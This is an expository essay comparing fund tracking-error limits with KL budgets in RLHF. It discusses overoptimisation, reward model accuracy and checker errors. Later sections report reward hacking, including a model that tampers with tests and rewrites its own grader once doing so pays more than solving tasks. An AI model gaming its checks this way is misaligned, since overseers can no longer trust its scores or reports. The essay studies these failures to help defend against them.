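| Benchmark (A / B / C) | Benchmark volatility | Fund volatility without the cap | Forecast gain without the cap | Forecast gain with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 30% / 20% | 24.9% | 25.5% | 0.56 points | 0.02 points |
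| 40% / 10% / 50% | 25.3% | 25.5% | 0.56 points | 0.53 points |

The second benchmark is poor because it has half its money in the stock with the lowest forecast. The capped manager sells more of C and almost none of B, which both reduces risk and raises the expected return. The first benchmark is already close to the best mix for its level of risk, so a manager who must stay fully invested can earn more only by taking more risk. With 2.3% of the fund in cash, and the same 5% premium over cash, the manager could stay under the cap and still gain 0.43 points. This fits Jorion's finding that the cap costs little when the benchmark is relatively inefficient. Jorion also finds that it costs little when the tracking-error limit is tight.

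Roll suggested another remedy, which is to fix the fund's market beta, its sensitivity to the market as a whole. *Another Look at Portfolio Optimization under Tracking-Error Constraints* fixes risk aversion and lets the tracking error vary, much as a developer might fix the KL penalty's weight $\beta$ and let the KL vary. Owners can also limit value at risk, the loss that a fund should exceed only with some small probability, or expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. *Reconciling Tracking Error Volatility and Value-at-Risk in Active Portfolio Management* (Lucchetti, Nicolau and colleagues, 2024) maps the lowest value at risk available at each tracking error. If the benchmark is risky enough, no portfolio within the tracking-error limit also meets the value-at-risk limit, and Palomba and Riccetti point out that the owner then has to relax one of them.

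### What a KL budget leaves in place

Roll's result has a close counterpart in tuning. Under the exponential formula for the best policy, the change in an answer's log-probability depends only on its score, apart from a constant for each prompt. Two answers to the same prompt with the same score therefore keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference, so tuning preserves every fault of the reference that the score does not reflect.

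Suppose the reference invents a source in 4% of its answers. If the reward model scores these answers just like the others, the tuned model will too, however small the KL budget. If the reward model gives them one extra point because a citation looks thorough, then with $\beta$ = 0.5 the rate rises to 24%, at a KL divergence of only 0.24 nats from the reference.

A KL budget limits how far the tuned model moves from the reference, but it doesn't ensure that the reference was acceptable. Developers also need absolute tests, such as a maximum rate of invented sources, that the tuned model must meet regardless of the reference's rate. These tests serve the same purpose as Jorion's cap on total volatility, and meeting them often uses little of the KL budget. Removing a behaviour that appears in a fraction $p$ of answers, while keeping the relative frequencies of all other answers the same, uses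 $-\log(1-p)$ nats. For the invented sources, this is 0.04 nats.

Removing a fault that appears in 99% of answers takes at least 4.6 nats of drift from the reference, so a tight budget might rule out every policy that passes the test. A portfolio's owner may reasonably relax either limit in that case, but a developer can do better by fixing the starting model with further supervised training and measuring drift from the repaired version.

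### Resetting the reference

Some training methods repeatedly move the reference during tuning. The simplest tunes for a while, replaces the reference with a copy of the current policy, and continues with the KL penalty measured from that copy.

In theory this does nothing that a smaller penalty could not do. Starting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, one full round at coefficient $\beta$ leads to a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. A second round multiplies this by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, and after $k$ rounds the policy is proportional to

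$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

This is the optimum of a single run from the original reference with coefficient $\beta/k$. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) also derive this result in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

In their experiments, however, the two were not equivalent. They tuned models to summarise Reddit posts and measured how often an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model, used in place of human judges, scored the tuned model's summary above a reference summary. For a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, reinforcement learning won 62.2% of comparisons with a fixed reference and 78.1% with resets. No value of $\beta$ with a fixed reference matched the resets. Resets also produced large gains for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model (68.5% to 76.4%) and a half-billion-parameter Qwen model (54.1%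 to 70.2%), but a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did not improve (82.5% to 82.0%).

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path of training. Within each round, the score rose quickly and then levelled off. The gradient shrank only after that, and the policy settled where small changes to its parameters barely changed the score. The reward model's errors on the policy's own summaries fell at the same time, so the next round began with a more accurate score. The researchers then penalised large gradients directly, and compared that method with resets and an ordinary KL penalty on a second dataset of general instructions. There, resets beat the KL penalty slightly at one model size (17.4% against 16.9%) and did worse at the other two (27.1% against 27.6%, and 49.2% against 52.8%). Resets can evidently help, but the advantage depends on the task and model.

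Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, applied the idea to DPO and two similar methods that learn directly from recorded preferences. They call the results trust-region methods because each update keeps the policy within a region around a recent version of itself. A *hard update* copies the policy into the reference after a fixed number of steps. A *soft update* mixes a fraction of the policy's parameters into the reference at every step.

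The motivation for moving the reference is a weakness of DPO. As the gap between preferred and rejected answers widens relative to the reference, the training signal weakens. If the probabilities of both recorded answers have started to fall, as often happens, the weak signal does little to reverse the decline, and the lost probability goes to answers outside the data. Moving the reference resets the gap and restores the signal.

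On a benchmark of general instructions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 18.2%. Soft updates to the reference raised it to 27.3% and hard updates to 27.7%. The update schedule mattered a great deal in comparisons of Reddit summaries judged by GPT-4. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, updating the reference every 512 steps won 47.4% of comparisons with ordinary DPO and lost 42.0%, but updating every 64 steps won 30.4% and lost 59.6%. With a 12-billion-parameter model, even the 512-step schedule lost slightly more often than it won. When Ackermann and colleagues tried moving references with DPO, their four models changed by between −1.4 and +1.8 points.

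### The total distance with a moving reference

Resetting the reference to the current policy returns the measured KL to zero without changing the policy. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each round uses a KL coefficient of $\beta = \sigma$. Each round then raises the average score by one standard deviation and ends 0.5 nats from its own reference. After four rounds, the average score has risen by four standard deviations and the policy is 8 nats from the original model, although the KLs measured in the four rounds add up to only 2 nats.

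In general, $k$ equal rounds of tuning toward the same score produce a total distance $k^2$ times that of one round. A developer who wants to stay within 8 nats over four rounds can therefore allow 0.5 nats in each, not 2. The total grows with the square of the number of rounds because KL behaves like a squared tracking error. If an owner reset the benchmark to the fund's current holdings every year, and the manager repeated the same trades four times at a tracking error of 2.6%, the fund's tracking error against the original benchmark would be 10.4%. With unrelated trades, it would be only 5.2%. Tuning toward a fixed score keeps moving the policy in the same direction, so a developer should expect the faster accumulation.

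The practical solution is to keep a copy of the original model and record the KL from it throughout training, as Gorbatovski and colleagues did. At small distances from the original, ordinary and trust-region methods had similar quality. At larger distances, the ordinary methods deteriorated earlier, so a given KL did less harm when training reached it by updating the reference. The researchers argue that moving away from the starting model is not bad in itself if the results improve.

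That argument depends on an independent measure of quality, such as GPT-4's ratings in their experiments. If the budget exists because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those in its training data, a reset is easier to justify after updating the reward model with new comparisons of the current policy's answers. Those comparisons extend the range of answers on which the reward model is reliable, whereas copying the policy into the reference does not. Similarly, a fund's benchmark should change when the owner's view of a neutral portfolio changes, not because the manager has moved away from the benchmark.

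### Large errors at a tiny distance

Even with a good reference, a small KL is not always reassuring. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that a policy can exploit large errors while staying close to the reference when the score has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a score above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows.

In the proof, the bad policy gives answers that score above a very high threshold $t$ a total probability of $c/t$, where $c$ is a fixed number. These answers add at least $c$ to the average score. As $t$ rises, they become rarer and the KL shrinks toward zero.

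Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$ under the reference, and take $c$ = 10.

| Threshold $t$ | Probability under the reference | Probability after tuning | Rise in average score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | one in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | one in a billion billion | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

If the huge scores are errors and the answers are no better than average, the true reward has not improved. If the score followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would require 112 nats.

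A cap on KL does not remove the incentive to exploit the score. The paper describes a policy that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the score, and how extreme the exploits are. Making the exploits more extreme raises the average score a lot for very little KL. The policy can offset that KL by exploiting less often or letting quality slip, and it loses less from lower quality once the average score is high. The paper therefore suggests that true reward is likely to end up near the reference's level.

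Their tests of real reward models found little sign of this danger. They examined two open models, Starling, which has 7 billion parameters, and another with 1.4 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify, but a sensible reference would not produce such strings. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. It was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and doing so would raise the average score by only about 0.02. If scores were normally distributed, the same KL divergence could raise the average by more than five standard deviations.

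This is good evidence about two fairly small reward models, but weaker evidence about rewards in general. Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but don't prove it. A grader that gives at most one point cannot have a heavy tail, but an uncapped reward for profit or program speed might. Capping such a reward before training removes the failure that heavy tails cause, and is simpler than finding a KL budget small enough to contain it.

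### Penalising rare answers more heavily

Another response is to change the measure of distance. Where KL averages the logarithm of the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts one:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1.$$

Moving from 50/50 to 80/20 gives a KL of 0.19 and a chi-squared of 0.36. Always giving an answer that the reference gave 1% of the time gives a KL of 4.6 and a chi-squared of 99. In the heavy-tailed example, chi-squared grows from about 100,000 in the first row to 100 million in the second, while KL approaches zero.

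The reason for preferring it is statistical. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show that chi-squared measures how well a reward model's accuracy on the reference's answers carries over to a new policy. The policy's average error equals the error on the reference's answers, weighted by the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

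$$\sqrt{1+\chi^2} \times \text{the root-mean-square error on the reference's answers}.$$

If the root-mean-square error is 0.2 points, a policy with a chi-squared of 0.36 can have an average error of at most 0.23 points, while one with a chi-squared of 99 could be off by 2 points on average. KL gives no such guarantee from the root-mean-square error alone.

The two penalties also lead to different policies. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ = 0.1, a KL penalty allows an answer to become up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as under the reference. Huang and colleagues combine both penalties, which limits the increase to roughly a factor of 11. Their method changes one line of DPO, replacing the log-ratio in the implicit reward with the ratio plus its logarithm. They prove that the number of comparisons needed to match another policy is proportional to that policy's $1+\chi^2$,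 so matching a policy with a chi-squared of 99 takes about ten times as many comparisons as matching one with a chi-squared of 9. DPO has no comparable guarantee, because the data may have to cover every policy it could choose, including bad ones. The result assumes bounded rewards, and the required data grow exponentially with the range of the rewards. The ideal coefficient also depends on quantities that a developer does not know.

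Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation $\rho$ between score and true reward on the reference's behaviour. They use it to derive a minimum true gain. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen this to the exact worst case. If $g$ is the gain in score, and both rewards are in standard deviations under the reference, then

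$$\text{true gain} \ge \rho g - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

The first term is the part of the true reward that is correlated with the score. The second is the largest loss the uncorrelated remainder could cause. The penalty on distance should therefore be heavier when the correlation is weaker.

The guarantee is very cautious. For the bell-curve policy with $\rho$ = 0.6, the guaranteed true gain peaks at 0.15 standard deviations, about 0.12 nats from the reference, and falls to zero at 0.42 nats, where well-behaved errors would give a true gain of 0.55. Even with $\rho$ = 0.9, the guarantee ends at about 1.4 nats, far below the 10 nats of the earlier 200-token example. It also requires the reference to have some chance of doing everything the tuned policy does, because, as Liu and colleagues note, the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward could be for behavior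 the reference never produces.

KL does bound the errors if they are well behaved.

| What the developer knows about the score's errors | Limit on the average overstatement that tuning adds |
|---|---|
| They lie in a range of width $M$ | $M\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ |
| Their tails are no fatter than a bell curve's, with standard deviation $\sigma_e$ | $\sigma_e\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ |
| They have a finite standard deviation $\sigma_e$ | $\sigma_e\sqrt{\chi^2}$ |

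If the score and the true reward both lie between 0 and 1, the errors have a range of at most 2. The first limit then allows an added overstatement of up to 0.2 at 0.02 nats and up to 1, the length of the whole scale, at 0.5 nats.

In practice, the difference between KL and chi-squared can be small. When Laidlaw and colleagues tuned a chat model, the reference scored 16.37 under a larger reward model. Tuning without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The best KL penalty reached 16.81 (with a standard deviation of 0.27 across runs), and the best chi-squared penalty reached 16.94 (0.07). Chi-squared was more consistent, but most of the benefit came from using a penalty at all.

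### Small changes that add up over many steps

Where the developer measures the distance matters more when an agent acts repeatedly, because a small change in each action can eventually take the agent to situations that the reference would almost never reach.

Suppose an agent turns a dial up or down one notch every minute. The reference policy turns it each way half the time, and the tuned policy turns it down 55% of the time. The KL divergence between them is 0.005 nats per action. After 400 minutes, the tuned policy has moved the dial down 40 notches on average, two standard deviations below the reference's average. The KL over the whole sequence is 2 nats, which reflects this shift much better than the per-action average.

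Laidlaw and colleagues compare *occupancy measures* instead, meaning how often each policy is in each situation and takes each action there. They trained controllers in simulations with deliberately flawed scores. The insulin controller's score, for instance, put too much weight on the cost of insulin. With a penalty on individual actions, the controller gave slightly less insulin each time, and the simulated patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The table gives median true rewards over five runs, with the best penalty coefficient for each method; less negative is better.

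| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |

In glucose control, switching from actions to occupancy produced almost all of the improvement, and switching from KL to chi-squared added little. The researchers chose the best coefficients using the true reward, which a developer normally cannot do. Occupancy is also harder to measure, because they had to train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimate the ratio from its output.

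The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, if the whole answer counts as a single action. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that they differ when a model holds long conversations or uses tools. A KL budget for an agent should therefore at least cover the complete task, because a limit per token or per action allows more total drift the longer the task runs.

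A fund's tracking error depends on the holdings its trades have produced, so it reflects the cumulative effect of a long series of small purchases in one direction. This makes it closer to an occupancy measure than to a count of trades.

### Errors close to the reference

All these measures treat unfamiliar answers as the dangerous ones, but a score can also be badly wrong about something the reference already does often. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes this precise with a model of five possible answers, in which every result can be calculated exactly.

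| Answer | Probability under the reference | True reward | Score with errors on rare answers | Score with an error on a common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The reference earns a true reward of 0.31. Tuning on the score that has errors on rare answers first raises this to 0.67, at a KL distance of about 1.2 nats, because the policy mostly shifts from answer a to answer c. Further tuning shifts it toward d and e, and the true reward falls. A KL budget of about 1.2 nats would be close to ideal.

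When the error is on a common answer, the true reward falls as soon as the policy moves away from the reference. At 0.06 nats, the true reward is down to 0.26, while the average score has risen from 0.75 to 0.81. Picking the better-scoring of two answers reduces the true reward to 0.18. The policy that always gives the worthless answer a is only 0.69 nats from the reference, and its chi-squared divergence is only 1. The best KL budget is therefore zero, and switching to chi-squared would not help.

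A second example shows that direction can matter more than distance. Suppose the reference gives each of three worthless answers a probability of one third, and the score wrongly gives the second answer 1 point. The average score then overstates the answers' value by 0.33. Raising the second answer's probability to 40%, at the third's expense, moves the policy only 0.013 nats from the reference but increases the overstatement to 0.40. Raising the first answer's probability to 70%, equally at the expense of the other two, moves the policy 0.28 nats but reduces the overstatement to 0.15.

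A developer can look for such errors before training by checking whether score and true reward are positively correlated across the reference's own answers. If they are not, the first small step of tuning will not raise the true reward. In the five-answer model, the correlation is 0.93 for the score with errors on rare answers and −0.43 for the one with the error on a common answer. Laidlaw and colleagues would not count the latter as a proxy, because their definition requires a positive correlation. But the correlation can be high over all prompts and still be negative for a particular kind, such as questions where flattery scores well. Even the score with a correlation of 0.93 led to overoptimisation later in tuning.

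Limits on the size of an edit have the same weakness when developers improve a system by rewriting its instructions. Wahi describes a production system in which the share of explanations passed by an AI judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0% after one prompt revision. The revised prompt used vocabulary that the judge favored, and the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

Portfolio managers face a related difficulty called the factor-alignment problem. A risk model describes stocks by their exposure to a limited set of common influences, or factors, and treats the rest of each stock's return as independent of the others. If the forecasts favour stocks that share a factor the model omits, positions in those stocks look safer than they are because their risks seem to cancel, so the optimiser takes more of them.

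Suppose a manager overweights 50 stocks by 1% each and underweights 50 others by 1% each. Each stock has 20% annual volatility that the risk model treats as independent of the other stocks, so the ex-ante tracking error is 0.20 × √(100 × 0.01²) = 2%. Now suppose the overweighted companies all gain from cheap shipping and the underweighted ones all lose from it, which adds 5% a year of volatility to the portfolio's return relative to its benchmark. If the risk model has no shipping factor, its estimate stays at 2%, while the true tracking error is √(2² + 5²), or about 5.4%.

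In both settings, the optimiser moves toward the dangers that its measure of distance misses. When daily returns eventually show that a fund's ex-post tracking error is far above the forecast, the manager can add the missing factor to $\Sigma$. KL has no equivalent term to correct. A developer who discovers that a common answer is scored too highly has to correct the score or use a distance built from the score's errors, like the constraint that Banerjee and colleagues proposed. Both options require the developer to find out where the score is wrong first.

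## Measuring how far the score can be trusted

Investment firms check a signal for errors by comparing its past forecasts with the returns that followed. The correlation between the two, called the information coefficient (IC), largely determines how much tracking error a firm should accept when acting on the signal. Reward models have a close equivalent, but a developer who measures it only once, before tuning, can miss the most important errors.

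### Skill and breadth

Useful forecasts of stock returns are often only slightly better than chance. A signal with an IC of 0.05 gets the direction of a stock's relative return right about 51.6% of the time, if forecasts and returns follow a joint normal distribution. The signal can still be valuable, because a manager can apply it to many stocks at once and the errors partly cancel.

Grinold expressed this in 1989 as the *fundamental law of active management*, whose later versions Menchero (2017) reviews in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*:

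$$\text{IR} \approx \text{IC} \times \sqrt{N}.$$

Here $N$ is the *breadth*, the number of independent bets. The law follows from the formula for the highest possible information ratio, $\sqrt{\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu}$. If the stocks' returns relative to the benchmark are independent, the formula reduces to the square root of the sum of $(\mu_i/\sigma_i)^2$, where $\sigma_i$ is the volatility of stock $i$. Grinold's rule for turning a signal into a forecast is $\mu_i = \sigma_i \times \text{IC} \times z_i$, where $z_i$ is the stock's score on the signal, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so each ratio $\mu_i/\sigma_i$ is $\text{IC} \times z_i$. The squared scores average 1, so the sum of the squared ratios is $\text{IC}^2 N$.

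With an IC of 0.05 and 100 independent bets, the IR is $0.05 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.5$. Doubling the IR takes either twice the IC or 400 bets. The best tracking error is $\text{IR}/(2\lambda)$, so a signal with half the IC should get half the tracking error.

Menchero warns that many practitioners use the number of stocks as the breadth, which overstates the IR. If the outcomes of the 100 bets have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about nine independent bets. The standard deviation of their average is then 0.33 instead of 0.10, and the IR falls from 0.5 to 0.15.

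### When accuracy itself varies

The fundamental law also treats the IC as constant. Even if it were, the measured IC would vary by chance from quarter to quarter, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. Qian and Hua (2004), in *Active Risk and Information Ratio*, showed that it varies more than this and the extra variation makes a fund riskier than its risk model predicts.

Their argument starts from the return of a single period, which is approximately $\text{IC}_t \times \sqrt{N} \times \tau_{\text{model}}$, where $\tau_{\text{model}}$ is the tracking error forecast by the risk model. If the manager holds $\tau_{\text{model}}$ and $N$ steady, only the IC changes over time, so

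$$\tau_{\text{actual}} = \text{std(IC)} \times \sqrt{N} \times \tau_{\text{model}}, \qquad \text{IR} = \frac{\text{average IC}}{\text{std(IC)}}.$$

The forecast is correct only when the standard deviation of the IC equals $1/\sqrt{N}$.

Qian and Hua tested this on 60 stock-picking strategies, using quarterly American data from 1987 to 2003. Every strategy had a target tracking error of 5% a year, but the actual tracking errors averaged 7.7% and ranged from 5.0% to 13.1%. One strategy favoured companies with high gross profits relative to their enterprise value. Its annualised IC averaged 0.024 and it covered about 2,700 stocks, so the fundamental law predicts an IR of about 1.26, compared with an actual IR of 0.90.

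The excess risk was partly predictable. Qian and Hua estimated a correction for each strategy from the first half of the data and used it to lower that strategy's target in the second half. The average tracking error was 4.7%, compared with 7.6% without the correction, and tracking error varied about half as much across strategies.

Varying accuracy also limits what breadth can achieve. Menchero cites a formula by Ding and Martin (2015):

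$$\text{IR} = \frac{\text{IC}\sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{1 - \text{IC}^2 + N\sigma_{\text{IC}}^2}},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{IC}}$ measures real changes in accuracy, apart from sampling noise. With an average IC of 0.05 and $\sigma_{\text{IC}}$ = 0.1, 100 bets give an IR of 0.35 and 10,000 bets give 0.50, which is almost exactly the ceiling of $\text{IC}/\sigma_{\text{IC}}$. The fundamental law would have promised 5. When a signal stops working, it stops working on thousands of stocks at once.

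### How long skill takes to prove

A fund's record contains so much noise that even a skilled manager needs years to demonstrate skill. The usual test is the t-statistic, which *Backtesting* defines as the average return divided by $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of returns and $T$ the number of periods. For annual returns relative to a benchmark,

$$t \approx \text{IR} \times \sqrt{\text{years}}.$$

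Researchers commonly ask for a t-statistic of at least 2. A manager with an IR of 0.5 needs 16 years to reach it, and the three-stock fund, with an IR of 0.21, would need about 91. These figures are averages, so a manager whose true IR is 0.5 has only an even chance of passing the test after 16 years. Short records are weak evidence even when they look excellent. Firstlinks, an investment publication, calculates that a manager with no skill has a 17% chance of showing an IR of 1 after one year.

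### Testing a reward model

In tuning, the counterpart of the IC is the correlation $\rho$ between proxy score and true reward. Breadth has no equally useful counterpart, because more independent bets make a fund's total return steadier, while more prompts only let the developer measure the average quality of answers more precisely. Like a signal's accuracy, a reward model's accuracy can vary, both across kinds of prompt and during training.

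A developer can measure this accuracy in several ways.

| Measurement | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Agreement with human choices held out from training | Errors on answers unlike those in the recorded comparisons |
| Correlation with a stronger judge on the reference's answers | Errors on answers that become common only after tuning |
| Correlation with a stronger judge on the tuned policy's answers | Errors that the judge shares |

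Only a test on the tuned policy's answers shows how far the score can be trusted once the policy has moved away from its reference. In a traffic simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, the score was the average speed of all vehicles, and the true reward depended on total commuting time. The two correlated well when cars drove the way people do. But the tuned controller used its cars to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while everyone behind those cars waited. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so no test on ordinary driving could have exposed the flaw.

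Collecting more comparisons of the reference's answers does not solve this. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward model usually cannot represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best compromise for the answers in its data. A straight line fitted to the curve $x^2$ has the same limitation. The best line for values of $x$ between 0 and 1 is never off by more than 0.17 in that range, but at $x$ = 2 it gives 1.83 instead of 4. Unlimited data between 0 and 1 would produce the same line.

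The prompts can change as well as the answers. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) adds a factor for the change in prompts to the chi-squared limit on the reward model's average error. If coding makes up 10% of the labelled prompts but 50% of the prompts in use, that factor is 1.67 even before the policy changes.

If score and true reward follow a joint bell curve, exponential reweighting raises both averages but leaves their correlation unchanged, so a lower correlation on the tuned policy's answers is a sign that the score's errors don't fit this pattern. But best-of-$n$ selection lowers the correlation even when the errors do fit, because it narrows the range of scores. Correlation also doesn't reflect any error that affects all the tuned answers equally. If every answer now opens with a phrase that earns half a point, the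 score overstates them all but ranks them as well as before. The developer should therefore also compare the average score with the average true reward, to check whether true reward has risen as much as $\rho$ predicted.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked the score's reliability and its average throughout training. The researchers trained a small model on questions with known answers, so they could check all 25,600 of its answers in each run. The reward was a judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct. These estimates differed from the actual frequency of correct answers by 0.074 on average, about half the figure for a conventional judge built on the same model. The average reward never overstated the policy's true accuracy, staying 0.04 to 0.06 below it for all 100 steps. Most uses of a reward model have no answer key, so the developer has to send a sample of the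 policy's answers to a stronger judge at intervals.

### Accuracy and results after tuning

Because tests during tuning are expensive, developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark. The evidence on whether this works is mixed. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported a correlation of 0.77 between its measurements and results after tuning. Later studies suggest the method's reliability depends heavily on how the developer uses the reward model.

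In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark in which a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. They used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from a fixed language model, and the benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. The benchmark identified the worst ones, but all reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 points produced about equally good policies, provided they came from the same model family as the policy and their training prompts resembled those used for tuning. When either condition failed, results dropped sharply, even for some of the highest-scoring reward models.

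Best-of-$n$ selection uses only the ranking of the answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. In reinforcement learning, the size of the score differences matters too. Each update raises or lowers an answer's probability in proportion to its score minus the average score. If the likely answers all get nearly the same score, the policy hardly changes, even if they are ranked correctly.

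To test this, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for the same policy, varying the share of training comparisons that came from the policy's own answers. They built a sixth by compressing the differences between the gold reward's scores without changing the ranking. The table shows four of the six.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on a public dataset's answers | Variance of scores on the policy's answers |
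|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the policy | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Half from the policy | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| None from the policy | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the scores and at −0.51 with accuracy on the public dataset. Its strongest correlation, 0.94, was with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to make the point, so the negative correlation with accuracy may not hold in general.

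For someone setting a KL budget, accuracy matters more than these correlations suggest. Under the square-root law, the true gain at a given KL depends on $\rho$ but not on the spread of the proxy score, so a small spread only slows tuning. Consistent with this, Razin and colleagues found that policies tuned with more accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward at a smaller KL. They also found that reward models with high accuracy on the public dataset but low accuracy on the policy's own answers tended to cause overoptimisation.

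Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, add that some reward model errors are harmless and some help. Suppose a prompt has an excellent answer worth 1 that the policy gives 1% of the time, a mediocre one worth 0.8 that it gives 30% of the time, and bad ones worth −1. The average is −0.44. Training pushes each answer up in proportion to its probability times how far its value exceeds the average, so the mediocre answer initially gets about 26 times as strong a push as the excellent one. The policy can get stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. A reward model that wrongly scored that answer −1 would avoid the problem.

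They therefore designed a version of accuracy that ignores ranking errors when the worse answer still scores below the policy's current average, since training will not favour such an answer. It usually predicted results better in tests with 13 reward models and four policies, but its correlation with the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports similarly weak rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-$n$ results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning.

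Two other experiments show that a reward model's benchmark accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. In *R-Align* (2026), two judges with similar benchmark results each supervised the training of the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction-following. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and concluded that how easily a reward model could be exploited mattered more than its benchmark score. The policy trained with the smallest tended to raise its score by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with the largest.

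Benchmarks are therefore useful for rejecting bad reward models but not for choosing among good ones. To choose among those, the developer needs short trial runs and comparisons of the policy's own answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives another reason to use the policy's own answers. Judges trained on other models' answers improved on tests of the same kind, but tuning the policy against them did not improve it.

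### Automatic checkers

For mathematics and code, a developer can often replace the reward model with a program that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs tests. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that such programs, unlike learned reward models, need no retraining as the policy improves. Learned judges also benefit from seeing the correct answer. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, they were about 10% more accurate when given a reference answer.

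Checkers still make mistakes. Shang and colleagues point out that mathematics checkers usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer, and that no set of tests covers everything a program should do. A checker that is almost always right about the reference's answers can still be a poor guide for tuning, because training can make the rare answers it misjudges common.

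Suppose the reference model tampers with the tests in 0.1% of its attempts at any task, and the checker passes those attempts. On an easy task that the model solves 40% of the time, about one in 400 passing answers is a cheat. On a hard task that it solves 0.01% of the time, ten out of eleven are. The checker is right about 99.9% of the reference's attempts on both tasks. Because tuning preserves the relative probabilities of answers with equal scores, a policy tuned until it always passes would cheat on the hard task 91% of the time. Its divergence from the reference would be 6.8 nats on that task, but if only one task in ten is this hard, that adds only 0.68 nats to the average.

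*Controllable AI* (2026) describes an experiment with this kind of loophole, in which a model could rewrite the program that graded its code. The model tried to tamper with the grader from the start, failed, and turned to solving the tasks. It went back to tampering once that raised its reward more than further improvement on the tasks did. A low rate of cheating early in training is therefore weak evidence about later training. Better evidence comes from inspecting passing answers to the hardest tasks and running them against tests that the policy cannot see or change.

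### Rerunning the evaluation

Gathering evidence seems much easier for a developer than for a fund's owner, who has to wait years for more of it. If a tuned model's answers are truly better by 0.05 standard deviations, testing it on $n$ independent prompts gives a t-statistic of about $0.05\sqrt{n}$. This reaches 2 with 1,600 prompts, which the developer can run in an afternoon.

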